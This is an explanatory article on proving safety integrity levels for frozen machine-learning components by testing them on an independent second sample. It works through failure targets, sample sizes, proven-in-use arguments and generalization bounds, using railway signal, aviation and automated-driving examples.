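# Proving the safety integrity of learned systems with a second independent sample, and the sample sizes that high integrity levels demand

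## Safety integrity levels and why learned systems are tested statistically

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for how rarely equipment may fail at a task on which someone's safety depends. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets out four levels, from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4, the most demanding, in IEC 61508, its general standard for functional safety in electrical, electronic and programmable equipment. Related standards cover process plants, machinery and nuclear power.

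Engineers have long applied these levels to relays, controllers and hand-written programs. A learned system is harder to grade because its behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. One way to grade it is to freeze the trained model, run it on a large second set of cases not used in training, and work out from the results how often it could be failing.

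A safety integrity level applies to a safety function, which is something the equipment has to do, at the right moment, to keep a risk acceptable. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), a short introduction to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When a worker lifts the cover to clean the blade, the machine cuts power to the motor and applies a brake. A hazard analysis might show that the brake has to act before the cover has opened more than 5 mm and that the blade has to stop within a second, and these requirements define the safety function. The function has to be more dependable if a failure would amputate a hand rather than bruise it, or if workers lift the cover many times a day rather than less than once a month.

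The SIL covers everything the function needs, here the interlock, the circuit, the motor and the brake together. So a neural network inside a larger system does not, strictly, have a SIL of its own. It is allotted a share of the failures allowed for the whole function.

Only dangerous failures count, meaning wrong outputs that can lead to harm. If the brake comes on while the cover is shut, production stops but nobody gets hurt. IEC 61508 measures dangerous failures in two ways. For a function that acts rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, it uses the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the function has to act. For a function that acts often or all the time, it uses the number of dangerous failures per hour.

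| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Each step up in SIL divides the permitted failures by ten. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a book chapter on the statistics behind the standard, explains that the lower edge of SIL 4, one failure in 100,000 demands, is a cap on what anyone may claim. It does not require a SIL 4 function to fail at least that often, as a literal reading would suggest. The drafters of the standard's third edition keep the cap on the grounds that it marks what relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

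One failure in 10⁸ to 10⁹ hours is one in roughly 11,000 to 114,000 years. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, engineers at the train maker Alstom, report that on the Copenhagen Metro the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is a SIL 4 function and vehicle door control is SIL 3. They add that learned models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, and that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it.

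Accuracy and SIL are not directly comparable, because accuracy counts every wrong output, including many that are harmless, while SIL limits only dangerous failures. For a function that acts on demand, a 1% error rate would be near the strict end of SIL 1. But a model that runs continuously, making one decision a second with 99% accuracy, averages 36 errors an hour, and SIL 1 allows it at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Excluding the harmless errors is unlikely to close a gap of more than six orders of magnitude.

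### Random failures and systematic faults

Equipment fails dangerously in two ways. The first is that hardware degrades, as when contacts wear or components burn out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but an engineer can count failures across many identical parts and calculate a rate. IEC 61508 calls these random hardware failures. All other failures are systematic. They come from a mistake that someone built in, such as a wrong specification, a forgotten requirement, a bug in the code or a botched modification. A systematic fault causes a failure every time the right circumstances arise, so replacing the part with an identical one does not help.

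In a set of overview slides, IEC (2022) says that designers in the 1970s worried mainly about random hardware failures, and that SILs exist because systematic failures became more important in complex systems. The slides cite a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. In about two thirds of the incidents, then, the primary cause was present before the equipment entered service.

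All software failures are systematic under the standard, since code does not wear out. The target failure rates in the table above are therefore hard to apply to software, because there is no obvious way to calculate how many mistakes programmers have left in it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of Part 1, states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. By convention, a developer may still claim the target failure rate if the work has met every requirement in the standard. An assessor who accepts a conventional program at SIL 3 has therefore checked how the developers worked, against requirements that grow stricter with the level, but normally nobody has observed the program's failure rate. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components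 from Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same principle in ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, which is that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

For hand-written code this is defensible, because a reviewer can compare a line of the program with the requirement it implements. With a learned system there is very little to compare against. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that the data specify what a learned component should do, and that the specification is always incomplete because no one can collect data for every possible input. The model has to interpolate between the examples, and it may do so badly. The report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background as evidence for a bear, a fault that no review of the source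 code would have caught.

Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland observe in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (2022) that a trained neural network is in principle a fairly simple formula, so a developer should have little trouble meeting the software requirements of a SIL. But most of the danger lies in the numbers fitted during training, and evidence about the development process covers only the formula. A network could therefore run on impeccably engineered software and still mistake a person for a shadow.

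The other difficulty is that learned systems are certain to make errors. When a conventional program fails a safety test, the developers find the bug and remove it, but a learned classifier that gets a validation case wrong will get the same case wrong again in service, and probably similar ones too. Braband and Schäbe ask whether anyone may put a system with such known errors into service, or whether validation has to be free of errors. They doubt that the stricter requirement is tenable, since errors may still turn up later in trials or operation. They conclude that operators will probably have to tolerate some errors, and with them a certain rate of dangerous failure. The National Academies reach much the same conclusion from an engineering perspective, saying that learned perception will never be perfect and designers have to plan for that.

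Once errors are tolerable in principle, someone has to determine how many there are. Statistical methods can be used for this even though software failures are systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* explains that a program that fails on a certain input will always fail on that input, but the inputs arrive more or less at random, and so the failures do too. The old objection that statistics cannot apply to software because systematic failures are not random is therefore wrong.

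The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Another appeared when a counter overflowed to zero and the software skipped its safety checks. Both faults were in the program from the start, but the failures would have looked random to anyone in the treatment room.

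The same reasoning applies to a frozen network. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, advise treating a learned system's errors as having a rate and counting that rate towards the limit for random failures. They describe a learned system as adding random dangerous failures caused by random behaviour of the software itself. This description is imprecise, because a frozen network usually gives the same output for the same input, but their advice does not depend on it.

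### Two routes to a proof

Braband and Schäbe (2022) describe two ways to show that the rate is low enough. One is analytical and starts from a model of the data. Safety proofs for computer architectures and data transmission already work this way, because engineers have a sensible mathematical model of how errors arise and can calculate from it. For a learned system, the engineer would need to understand, at least in part, the process that generates the inputs. This approach is promising for sensor readings that obey known physics, and for learning methods with a more transparent structure than neural networks. Braband and Schäbe suggest support vector machines, which separate classes of data by a boundary with provable properties.

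Their paper from 2020 works through a deliberately simple case. A system sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured value X. Each class has a normal distribution, with its own mean m and spread σ, and the rule is to answer "left" whenever X is at most some threshold z. The probability of calling a "left" object "right" is then

1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That would be the whole proof if anyone knew m_L and σ_L. In practice the system has to estimate them from training data, so the engineer replaces them with pessimistic confidence limits and adds an allowance for the chance that the true values lie outside those limits. Even this toy calculation gets complicated, as the paper admits. It also depends entirely on the data really being normal, which in a real application the engineer would have to justify.

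Classifying camera images is much harder than that. The paper ends with a challenge to readers to build a safety argument for a classifier of two-dimensional points when the underlying distribution is unknown. If that is a research problem, an engineer with a deep network cannot simply choose the analytical route.

The statistical route does without any understanding of the model. It treats the learned system as a black box and goes as follows:

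1. Train the model, including all tuning and any choice between candidate versions.
2. Freeze it, so that its parameters stay the same throughout the test and afterwards in service.
3. Draw a second sample: new cases, gathered independently of all the data behind the first step, in which situations occur as often as they will in operation.
4. Run the frozen model on every case and compare its output with the correct answer, which the testers have to know.
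5. From the number of cases and the number of dangerous failures among them, infer an upper limit on the true failure rate.

If the upper limit lies below the target, the system passes. The limit's confidence level, usually 95% or 99%, is the proportion of repeated tests in which a limit calculated this way would lie above the true rate. For a test with n cases and no failures, the 95% limit is about 3/n. The cases can come from simulation or from running the system in real operation while its outputs control nothing.

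Both the analytical and the statistical proof rest on an assumption about the world outside the model. The analytical proof assumes a form for the data distribution, while the statistical proof assumes only that the testers drew their sample from that distribution, whatever its form. This much weaker assumption is the main attraction of testing. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) also puts direct measurement of the failure rate first among its categories of evidence, with the pass rate on a representative set of tests as the simplest form. It warns that the input space of most safety-relevant applications is too complex to sample completely, so the result depends heavily on how the testers select their cases.

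Statistical testing requires many cases. Braband and Schäbe think that test results or operating experience can usually demonstrate only low levels such as SIL 1, and that higher levels will need analysis. Still, they call the statistical approach feasible, especially where a system can collect its data automatically. But nobody yet knows how to do the analysis they recommend for higher levels on a large neural network.

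### Proven in use

Braband and Schäbe describe the statistical route as equivalent to an argument that safety engineers already use, called proven in use, in which they accept a component because it has a record of operating without dangerous failure. They usually make this argument for an existing product that someone wants to use for a new purpose, such as an off-the-shelf part that its maker never intended for safety work, or a device certified for a lower level than the new use demands.

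*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) traces how the standards treat the idea of judging software from its record. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 offers a simple statistical model for doing this. The annex is informative, which means it gives guidance but imposes no requirements, and engineers have argued about it for years. The new edition of Part 7, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), revises the annex with new wording, explanations and examples. Voting on the edition closed on 13 November 2026.

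The 2003 edition of the railway standard EN 50129 recommended, for SIL 3 and 4, a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience with different equipment, together with safety analysis and detailed documentation. A million hours without a dangerous failure gives a 95% upper limit on the dangerous failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is in the SIL 1 band, so the recommendation makes sense only as a supplement to other evidence.

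Schäbe and Braband use a limit theorem to justify predicting future failures from a record of past hours. If a product contains a number of faults, each of which random outside influences trigger only rarely and independently of the others, and conditions stay the same over time, then the failures taken together come close to a Poisson process, the standard model for events that arrive independently at a constant average rate. Because the rate is constant, an engineer can estimate it from past hours and apply it to future ones. The paper cites the statistician Littlewood, who in 1975 had already described the result as giving "carte blanche to the reliability engineer" to assume a Poisson distribution.

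The carte blanche has conditions attached, and Schäbe and Braband reduce them to three:

- The component must have operated in an environment that is typical of its intended use, with all the variation that belongs to it, and the units in the record must be similar to one another. A component with a bug fix usually counts as a different component.
- It must be possible to observe every failure, and someone must have recorded them all.
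- Someone must also have recorded all times of use, including when each unit was out of service and when its use ended.

Schäbe and Braband remark that these conditions are simply the requirements for a good statistical sample, but they are easy to break. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, failed because of software that its engineers had reused from Ariane 4. Schäbe and Braband assume that the component had worked without error in all 116 missions of the older rocket. But Ariane 5 flew a different path with greater horizontal acceleration, so those missions did not represent the conditions it would meet. A value in the software went out of range, and the computers on both the main and the back-up platform crashed.

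The Therac-25's record before its first overdose, in June 1985, looked reassuring but was too short to demonstrate even SIL 1. From rough assumptions about the number of machines and patients, Schäbe and Braband estimate about 50,000 treatments without an incident up to the day before the overdose. They count each treatment as an hour of operation, which is generous for a machine that treated perhaps 20 patients a day. SIL 1 would still have required 300,000 hours.

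*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) compares ways to fit such components into existing safety standards. It rates proven in use as the cheapest and easiest, but lists the long period of use and the strict conditions as its drawback. Testing on a second sample eases part of this drawback, though it requires the same volume of evidence. The testers build up the record before the system controls anything, and because they know the correct answer to each case, they can see failures that would go unnoticed in service.

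Under the condition about bug fixes, correcting one fault turns a component into a different one. A model that adjusts its parameters in service therefore becomes a different component after every update, and its earlier results no longer apply to it. The statistical proof given here covers only systems that finish training before they enter service and then stay unchanged. Braband and Schäbe restrict their discussion to such systems and call the case of self-learning systems far more complicated.

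## Setting the failure target for the learned part

Before anyone can test the learned part of a safety function, an engineer has to decide which of its errors are dangerous, what unit to count them in, and how much of the function's permitted failure rate the learned part may use up.

### Which errors are dangerous

Suppose a train has a signal reader, a learned system that watches the line through a camera and reports whether the next signal is red or green. If it reads red as green, the train enters a stretch of track that another train may occupy. If it reads green as red, the train stops unnecessarily and delays its passengers. Only the first error counts against the SIL. The second reduces availability, and the operator needs a separate limit for it. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* likewise lists the spurious trip rate (how often a safety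 system acts without cause) as a separate measure.

Missing a red signal altogether is as dangerous as reading it as green. So is picking up a green signal from the neighbouring track when the train's own signal is red. An answer of "unsure" is harmless if the train brakes in response. The testers should decide which outputs count as dangerous before the test, because afterwards they will be tempted to call an awkward error harmless.

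The limit on availability errors is necessary because a reader could avoid every dangerous error by always answering "red". Most classifiers have a threshold that trades one kind of error for the other. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* points out that false negatives, such as a missed pedestrian, may be more harmful than false positives and harder for later processing to catch. A developer may therefore prefer a model with fewer false negatives, even if it raises occasional false alarms.

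### Per demand or per hour

IEC 61508 draws the line between its on-demand and hourly measures at one demand a year. Hokstad, in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction somewhat arbitrary. There is some arithmetic behind it, though. To a first approximation,

dangerous failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure on demand.

One demand a year is roughly one every 10,000 hours. At that rate, the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻¹ per demand equals 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is also the SIL 1 limit for functions measured by the hour. The two measures also agree at the other three levels.

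The two limits differ widely for a function that acts often. Suppose the train meets one red signal an hour. The on-demand limit for SIL 1 would let the reader misread one red signal in ten, or one every ten hours. The hourly limit allows the whole function one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The hourly limit is the right one here, and using the on-demand limit instead would make the target 10,000 times too lax.

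Railway engineers do not have to choose, because the SIL table in EN 50129 contains only hourly rates. In a post to a system safety mailing list, *SIL ratings to be scrapped?*, Mencke (2013) quotes the standard's reasons, which are that a single measure leaves less ambiguity and that engineers can model any on-demand system as a continuous one.

A tester still wants a figure per demand, since each test case is a demand. The engineer gets it by dividing the hourly limit by the number of demands per hour, so its accuracy depends on the assumed demand rate. If the train meets ten red signals an hour, the signal reader's allowed failure probability at each one is a tenth of what it would be at one red signal an hour. An operator who moves the train to a busier line therefore has to redo the calculation.

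### The learned part's share

Braband and Schäbe (2022) divide the safety case for a learned function into two parts. The first covers the hardware and software on which the model runs, and possibly the tools that fitted its parameters, while the second covers the model's decisions. Failures in either part count toward the same tolerable failure rate.

In 2020 Braband and Schäbe had put figures on this for their toy classifier of "left" and "right" objects. At SIL 1 the probability of failure on demand may not exceed 0.1. They suggest giving 0.05 to hardware failures and 0.05 to the algorithm, and then divide the algorithm's half again:

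0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

Here α is the probability of the dangerous error, classifying a "left" object as "right", when the mean and spread of the "left" class are at their pessimistic limits. γ is the probability that a true value is worse than its limit. It appears twice, once for the mean and once for the spread.

If both true values lie within their limits, the probability of a dangerous error is at most α. If either lies outside, the bound α may not hold, and the engineer has to assume that the system will fail. The chance that either lies outside is at most 2γ, so the total probability of a dangerous error is at most α + 2γ.

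Uncertainty about the parameters uses up part of the budget because the training data are finite. If the engineer knew the mean and spread of the "left" class exactly, the whole 0.05 could go to α, and the threshold could sit 1.64 spreads above the mean. With 100 training examples of "left" and the split above, the threshold has to sit about 2.56 spreads above the estimated mean. If the "right" class has the same spread and a mean four spreads higher, the higher threshold reduces availability by raising the share of "right" objects that the system calls "left" from about 1% to about 7%.

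For SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, the same split raises the threshold to about six spreads, and the system would misread nearly every "right" object. Even with unlimited training data, the threshold would fall only to about four spreads and the system would still misread about half of them, because the two classes overlap too much for SIL 4.

Braband and Schäbe add that treating γ as a probability is a Bayesian interpretation, which requires a prior belief about the parameters. Testers who use a second sample usually accept a 5% risk that their 95% limit is too low, and don't count that risk toward the failure budget. If they did, as Braband and Schäbe do with γ, the 5% would use up the algorithm's entire allowance of 0.05 at SIL 1. Failure rates from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

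Braband and Schäbe offer the equal split only as a possibility, and other splits are equally legitimate. Raising the model's share has little effect, since even the whole budget would only double its limit, while each step up in SIL divides the limit by ten. Reducing the share matters more than raising it, because a cut from a half to a tenth makes the limit five times stricter.

### Targets for the signal reader

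This example allocates half the budget to the signal reader and the other half to the camera, the computer, the brakes and everything else. At one red signal an hour, the signal reader's limits are as follows.

| Level | Limit for the whole function, per hour | Limit for the reader, per red signal | One misread red signal in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 million |
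| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 20 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 200 million |

A fleet of 100 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would meet 500,000 red signals a year. A reader exactly at the SIL 1 limit would misread two or three of them a year, and one at the SIL 4 limit would misread one in 400 years. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the SIL 4 limit would take a test of about 600 million red signals without a failure.

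Many of these errors would cause no collision, because the track beyond the signal is often empty. The risk analysis that set the SIL may already have allowed for this. If it did, the engineer must not relax the target for the same reason, because that would count the same risk reduction twice.

The choice of unit can make the same target look impossible or easy. The train makes a single decision from all the images of a red signal. If it meets one red signal an hour, the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour for the whole function is also 10⁻⁸ per red signal. This is extremely strict, but it refers to an event that testers can count. A camera taking ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, and dividing the limit among them gives 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per image, which no one could hope to demonstrate. That division treats every image as a separate opportunity for a dangerous failure, although a red signal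 in view for 20 seconds appears in only 200 of them.

A failure target stated per image can also look stricter than it is. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is unusable in a car that can accept only one failure in 10⁹ images. At ten images a second, the acceptable rate allows 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ wrong images per hour. If each wrong image were a dangerous failure, the car would miss even SIL 1, although one in 10⁹ sounds like SIL 4. A rate per image is meaningless for safety without knowing how many images the system takes in an hour and how many wrong ones it takes to cause a failure.

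### From a sign to its images

Pai (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, works through an aviation example of the second of those conversions in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The paper derives the requirements for a neural network that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The system, which Pai adapted from an earlier case study, warns the crew if it confirms a sign.

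Aviation regulators set a maximum probability for each failure according to its severity, rather than using SILs. Pai keeps the case study's rating of "minor" for a failure of this alert, because the pilots are still watching for signs themselves and the system only backs them up. The limit for a minor failure is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety analysis allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs, about a tenth of the total allowed for a four-hour flight. An average flight passes two such signs, so Pai halves this figure to get what is in effect a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

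The next step is to connect the sign to the images of it. The taxiing speed, the pilot's reaction time, the braking power and the distance at which the camera can see a sign leave time for 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12, in any order, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If p is the probability of failing on one image and the images are independent of one another, then

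P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai leaves some margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, at which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. On this calculation, a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would miss only one sign in 20,000.

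This lenient target depends on the images being independent, which Pai acknowledges they are not. Pai therefore uses the formula only to set the requirement and says that engineers must verify the system on realistic, correlated images. Pai also argues that the requirement meets the safety objective by construction, but this is true only if the images are independent. If the network missed a given sign either in all 12 images or in none, p = 0.1 would mean missing one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

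With the same rule of 6 out of 12, the formula would let a signal reader that is wrong on 2.5% of images pass at SIL 4. That error rate is within the range that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give as typical of learned models. Because the formula can mislead this much, it is safer to set the binding target for the whole sign or signal and use the rate per image as a guide for developers.

Developers of road vehicles have made similar calculations. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception in automated driving, bounds the probability of a misperception by the chance that the detector fails in 14 or more of 55 frames, again assuming independence. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* suggests also limiting the number of successive errors. Such a limit seems to suit video better, since a filter can remove scattered errors much more easily than a long run of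 them.

Pai's example also shows that a false alarm can be a safety problem. In the safety analysis, an unnecessary alert and a missing one are two forms of the same malfunction, with the same severity. Lowering the number of detections needed to confirm a sign would catch more signs but would probably also produce more false alerts. Pai leaves false detections to future work and concedes that omitting them makes the present requirements too optimistic.

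### A target without a SIL

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems for driverless vehicles in the EU and sets no SILs. It requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art. According to a footnote, 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" when such systems first come to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, chiefly for automated valet parking, and left the footnote unchanged.

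In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, official guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that the figure is only an example. It comes from accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars across the EU, so it does not reflect any particular vehicle or route. A manufacturer could count fatalities per kilometre or per trip instead, and would compare a robotaxi with taxis and a driverless shuttle with buses.

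The footnote's figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour is a rate of deaths. It happens to equal the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, but SILs are defined by the rate of dangerous failures of one function, and many of those failures kill nobody. To derive a target for learned perception, the manufacturer therefore has to estimate how often an error would lead to a death.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which relates perception errors to the mean time between failures of an automated vehicle, covers part of this estimate. For each of three speed ranges, it multiplies the probability of driving at that speed by the probability of then being in a potentially dangerous traffic situation. Its figures add up to about 0.2, so about one missed object in five would occur in such a situation. If half of the 10⁻⁷ is allotted to perception and, pessimistically, every miss in a dangerous situation kills one person, the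 limit for perception would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, between the signal reader's limits for SIL 2 and SIL 3.

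## Why the proof needs a second, independent sample

A developer who has set a failure target usually has plenty of labelled cases already in the training data. Counting the model's errors on those cases would give too low a figure, because training adjusts the model's parameters until it makes few errors on them.

In the extreme case, a lookup table stores every training image with its answer and calls anything else "green", so it makes no errors on the training data and misreads every new red signal. Real models fall somewhere in between, and you can't tell where from the training error. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists training and test error rates for several neural networks. One network, which classified handwritten digits, got 1.7% of its training images and 2.1% of its test images wrong. Another, trained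 by the same method to classify small photographs, got 0.13% of its training images wrong but 16% of its test images.

If a model misclassifies a training case, it will probably get similar cases wrong in use, unless that case is a harmless outlier. Braband and Schäbe conclude that a developer needs either a perfect score on the training data or a good way to calculate the error probability. A perfect score is not enough, because a lookup table that only stores the training data would also get one.

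### How a held-out set loses its value

Developers therefore hold some cases back. They usually split their collection into training data to determine the parameters, tuning data to compare versions and set thresholds, and test data for a final check. Machine learning engineers call the tuning data the "validation set", which can cause confusion because in safety engineering validation means checking the finished system.

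A held-out set gives a fair estimate of the error rate the first time a developer uses it. Later estimates are less reliable because the developer keeps the versions that scored well, and some of those scored well by luck.

Suppose a developer trains 200 versions of the signal reader and every one of them misreads 1% of red signals. The developer tests them all on the same 1,000 red signals. A version makes ten errors on average, but the counts vary by chance, and the best of the 200 will probably make only two or three. If the developer reports that score, that version appears to have an error rate of 0.2% or 0.3%, but on 1,000 new red signals it would make about ten errors.

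This calculation assumes that the versions err independently. In practice, versions trained on the same data tend to fail on the same cases, so the best score overstates performance by less than the calculation suggests, but it is hard to know how much less.

This can happen with a single model as well as with 200 separate ones. A developer who stops training when the held-out error is lowest has picked the best of many snapshots of one model. Reading through the held-out errors and adjusting the model to fix them does even more damage.

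Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured the effect in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by following the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that developers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. They attributed the drop more to slightly harder images than to overuse of the old test sets. The models kept roughly the same ranking. This is reassuring for someone choosing the best model, but less so for a safety claim, which depends on the error rate itself.

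Another problem with public test sets is that their answers are online and can end up in training data. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave language models problems from mathematics competitions as soon as the organisers released them. They found strong signs that models had been trained on problems from an older competition, AIME 2024. The best models also did well on the new problems, which results from the older competition could not have established.

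Even an untouched test set cannot expose misbehaviour caused by unbalanced or insufficient training data if both sets come from the same collection, as Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) observe in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. If nobody recorded signals in snow, neither the training set nor the test set will include them. Wiesbrock and Großmann want testers to specify their tests independently of development, as they already do for conventional software. For the same reason, the second sample has to be collected separately from the first.

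### Bounding the error from the training data

Statistical learning theory, which studies how a model's error on a sample relates to its error on new cases, offers a way to manage without a second sample. Its classical bounds add a safety margin to the observed error. In the simplest version,

true error ≤ observed error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of cases, M is the number of different models that training could have produced, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The cases have to be independent and come from the same distribution as those in use.

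The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For one fixed model, the probability that the true error exceeds the observed error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Training picks one model out of M, and any of them might have a low observed error on this sample by chance, so the bound must be multiplied by M. Setting the result equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many cases. With a target of 10⁻³, 95% confidence, no observed errors and only one possible model, the formula requires ln 20 / (2 × 10⁻⁶), or about 1.5 million cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a requirement of 2,995 cases for an error-free test with the same target and confidence.

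These two numbers describe the same test. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every error rate, including rates near one half, where chance moves the count most, so it wastes data when errors are rare. If the model makes no errors on the sample, a sharper calculation is possible. A model with error rate p gets through n cases without an error with probability at most e^(−pn). Multiplying by M as before gives

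true error ≤ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Here the error bound is inversely proportional to the number of cases rather than to its square root, so a tenfold improvement takes only ten times as many cases. The table gives the number of error-free cases that each formula requires for a target of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence.

| How the developer arrived at the model | Square-root bound | Error-free bound |
|---|---|---|
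| Fixed it before anyone drew the sample | 1.5 million | 3,000 |
| Chose it from 200 versions by their scores on the sample | 4.1 million | 8,300 |
| Trained a network with a million one-bit parameters on the sample | 350 billion | 690 million |

The top row is the case of a second sample, where M is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the complexity of the model no longer matters. The middle row shows that the developer with 200 versions could have claimed the target with 8,300 error-free cases instead of 3,000. The bottom row is the case where the training data have to serve as the proof. Most real networks would need even more cases than it shows, because they have more than a million parameters and store each in more than one bit. Classical theory has subtler measures of complexity than a count of possible models, but they are generally about as unhelpful for large networks.

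Newer bounds replace the count with a measure of how much information training put into the model. In one version, if a developer can describe the finished network in L bits using a code fixed in advance, L × ln 2 replaces ln M. This helps a great deal if the network compresses well. But even with no errors on 60,000 training cases, meeting a target of 10⁻³ requires a description of at most 82 bits, about ten characters of plain text.

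Published upper limits on the error rates of neural networks have fallen. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained a limit of about 16% on a simplified digit-recognition task. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, brought the limit for handwritten digits below 2%, which is still more than ten times a target of 10⁻³. They did this partly by using some of the data to choose a starting point and calculating the limit from the rest, which made the method more like a test on a second sample.

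*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* suggested that such bounds might one day give learned classifiers better safety cases than those for conventional software, which rarely include a failure probability. That may yet happen for small models, but a developer of a large network who can collect a few thousand new cases can reach a bound of 10⁻³ much more easily by testing the network on them.

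### The Siemens competition

In 2021 the train maker Siemens Mobility held a contest that invited students to argue that they had met a safety target on a problem its engineers had made as easy as possible. The contest flyer, *Artificial Intelligence Dependability Assessment* (2021), explains that anyone who cannot solve the simple problem has little hope of solving a complex one.

The rules Siemens issued describe a two-player game. An assessor picks a region of a square and a probability distribution, draws points at random, and labels those inside the region red and the rest green. A safety expert receives the labelled points, trains a classifier, and has to give an upper limit for the probability that it will misclassify the next point. As with the signal reader, the only dangerous error is calling a red point green. The challenge is to justify the limit well enough that lives could depend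 on it, not to find the pattern, which a person can often see at a glance in two dimensions.

The data had almost none of the difficulties of real data. All the labels were correct, the colours did not overlap, and the points were drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The target was lenient, at one dangerous error in 1,000. Each team received three data sets of different sizes and shapes. The smallest had 1,000 points, but published accounts differ on whether the largest had 10,000 or 50,000, and the sizes are not in the rules.

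Students from 18 universities in 15 countries submitted 32 entries, using nearly every known kind of model, from classical statistics to neural networks. No team could justify theoretically that its model would meet the target. A few met it or came close on new points, but some of those did so only by classifying so many green points as red that the classifier would have been useless. In more than half the cases, the results on the new points were worse than the team had forecast. The jury still awarded three first prizes and five second prizes, for qualities such as originality and the best balance of safety and availability.

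Ecosyste.ms' *Siemens Mobility's AI Dependability Assessment Challenge* includes the summary of an entry from Aachen. The team trained a neural network with extra penalties for dangerous errors and had it give the safer answer when unsure. The team's limits on the misclassification rate for the three data sets were 15.23%, 8.63% and 5.45%, which it called reliable "though not guaranteed". These limits cover all misclassifications, but even the lowest is more than 50 times the target for dangerous ones.

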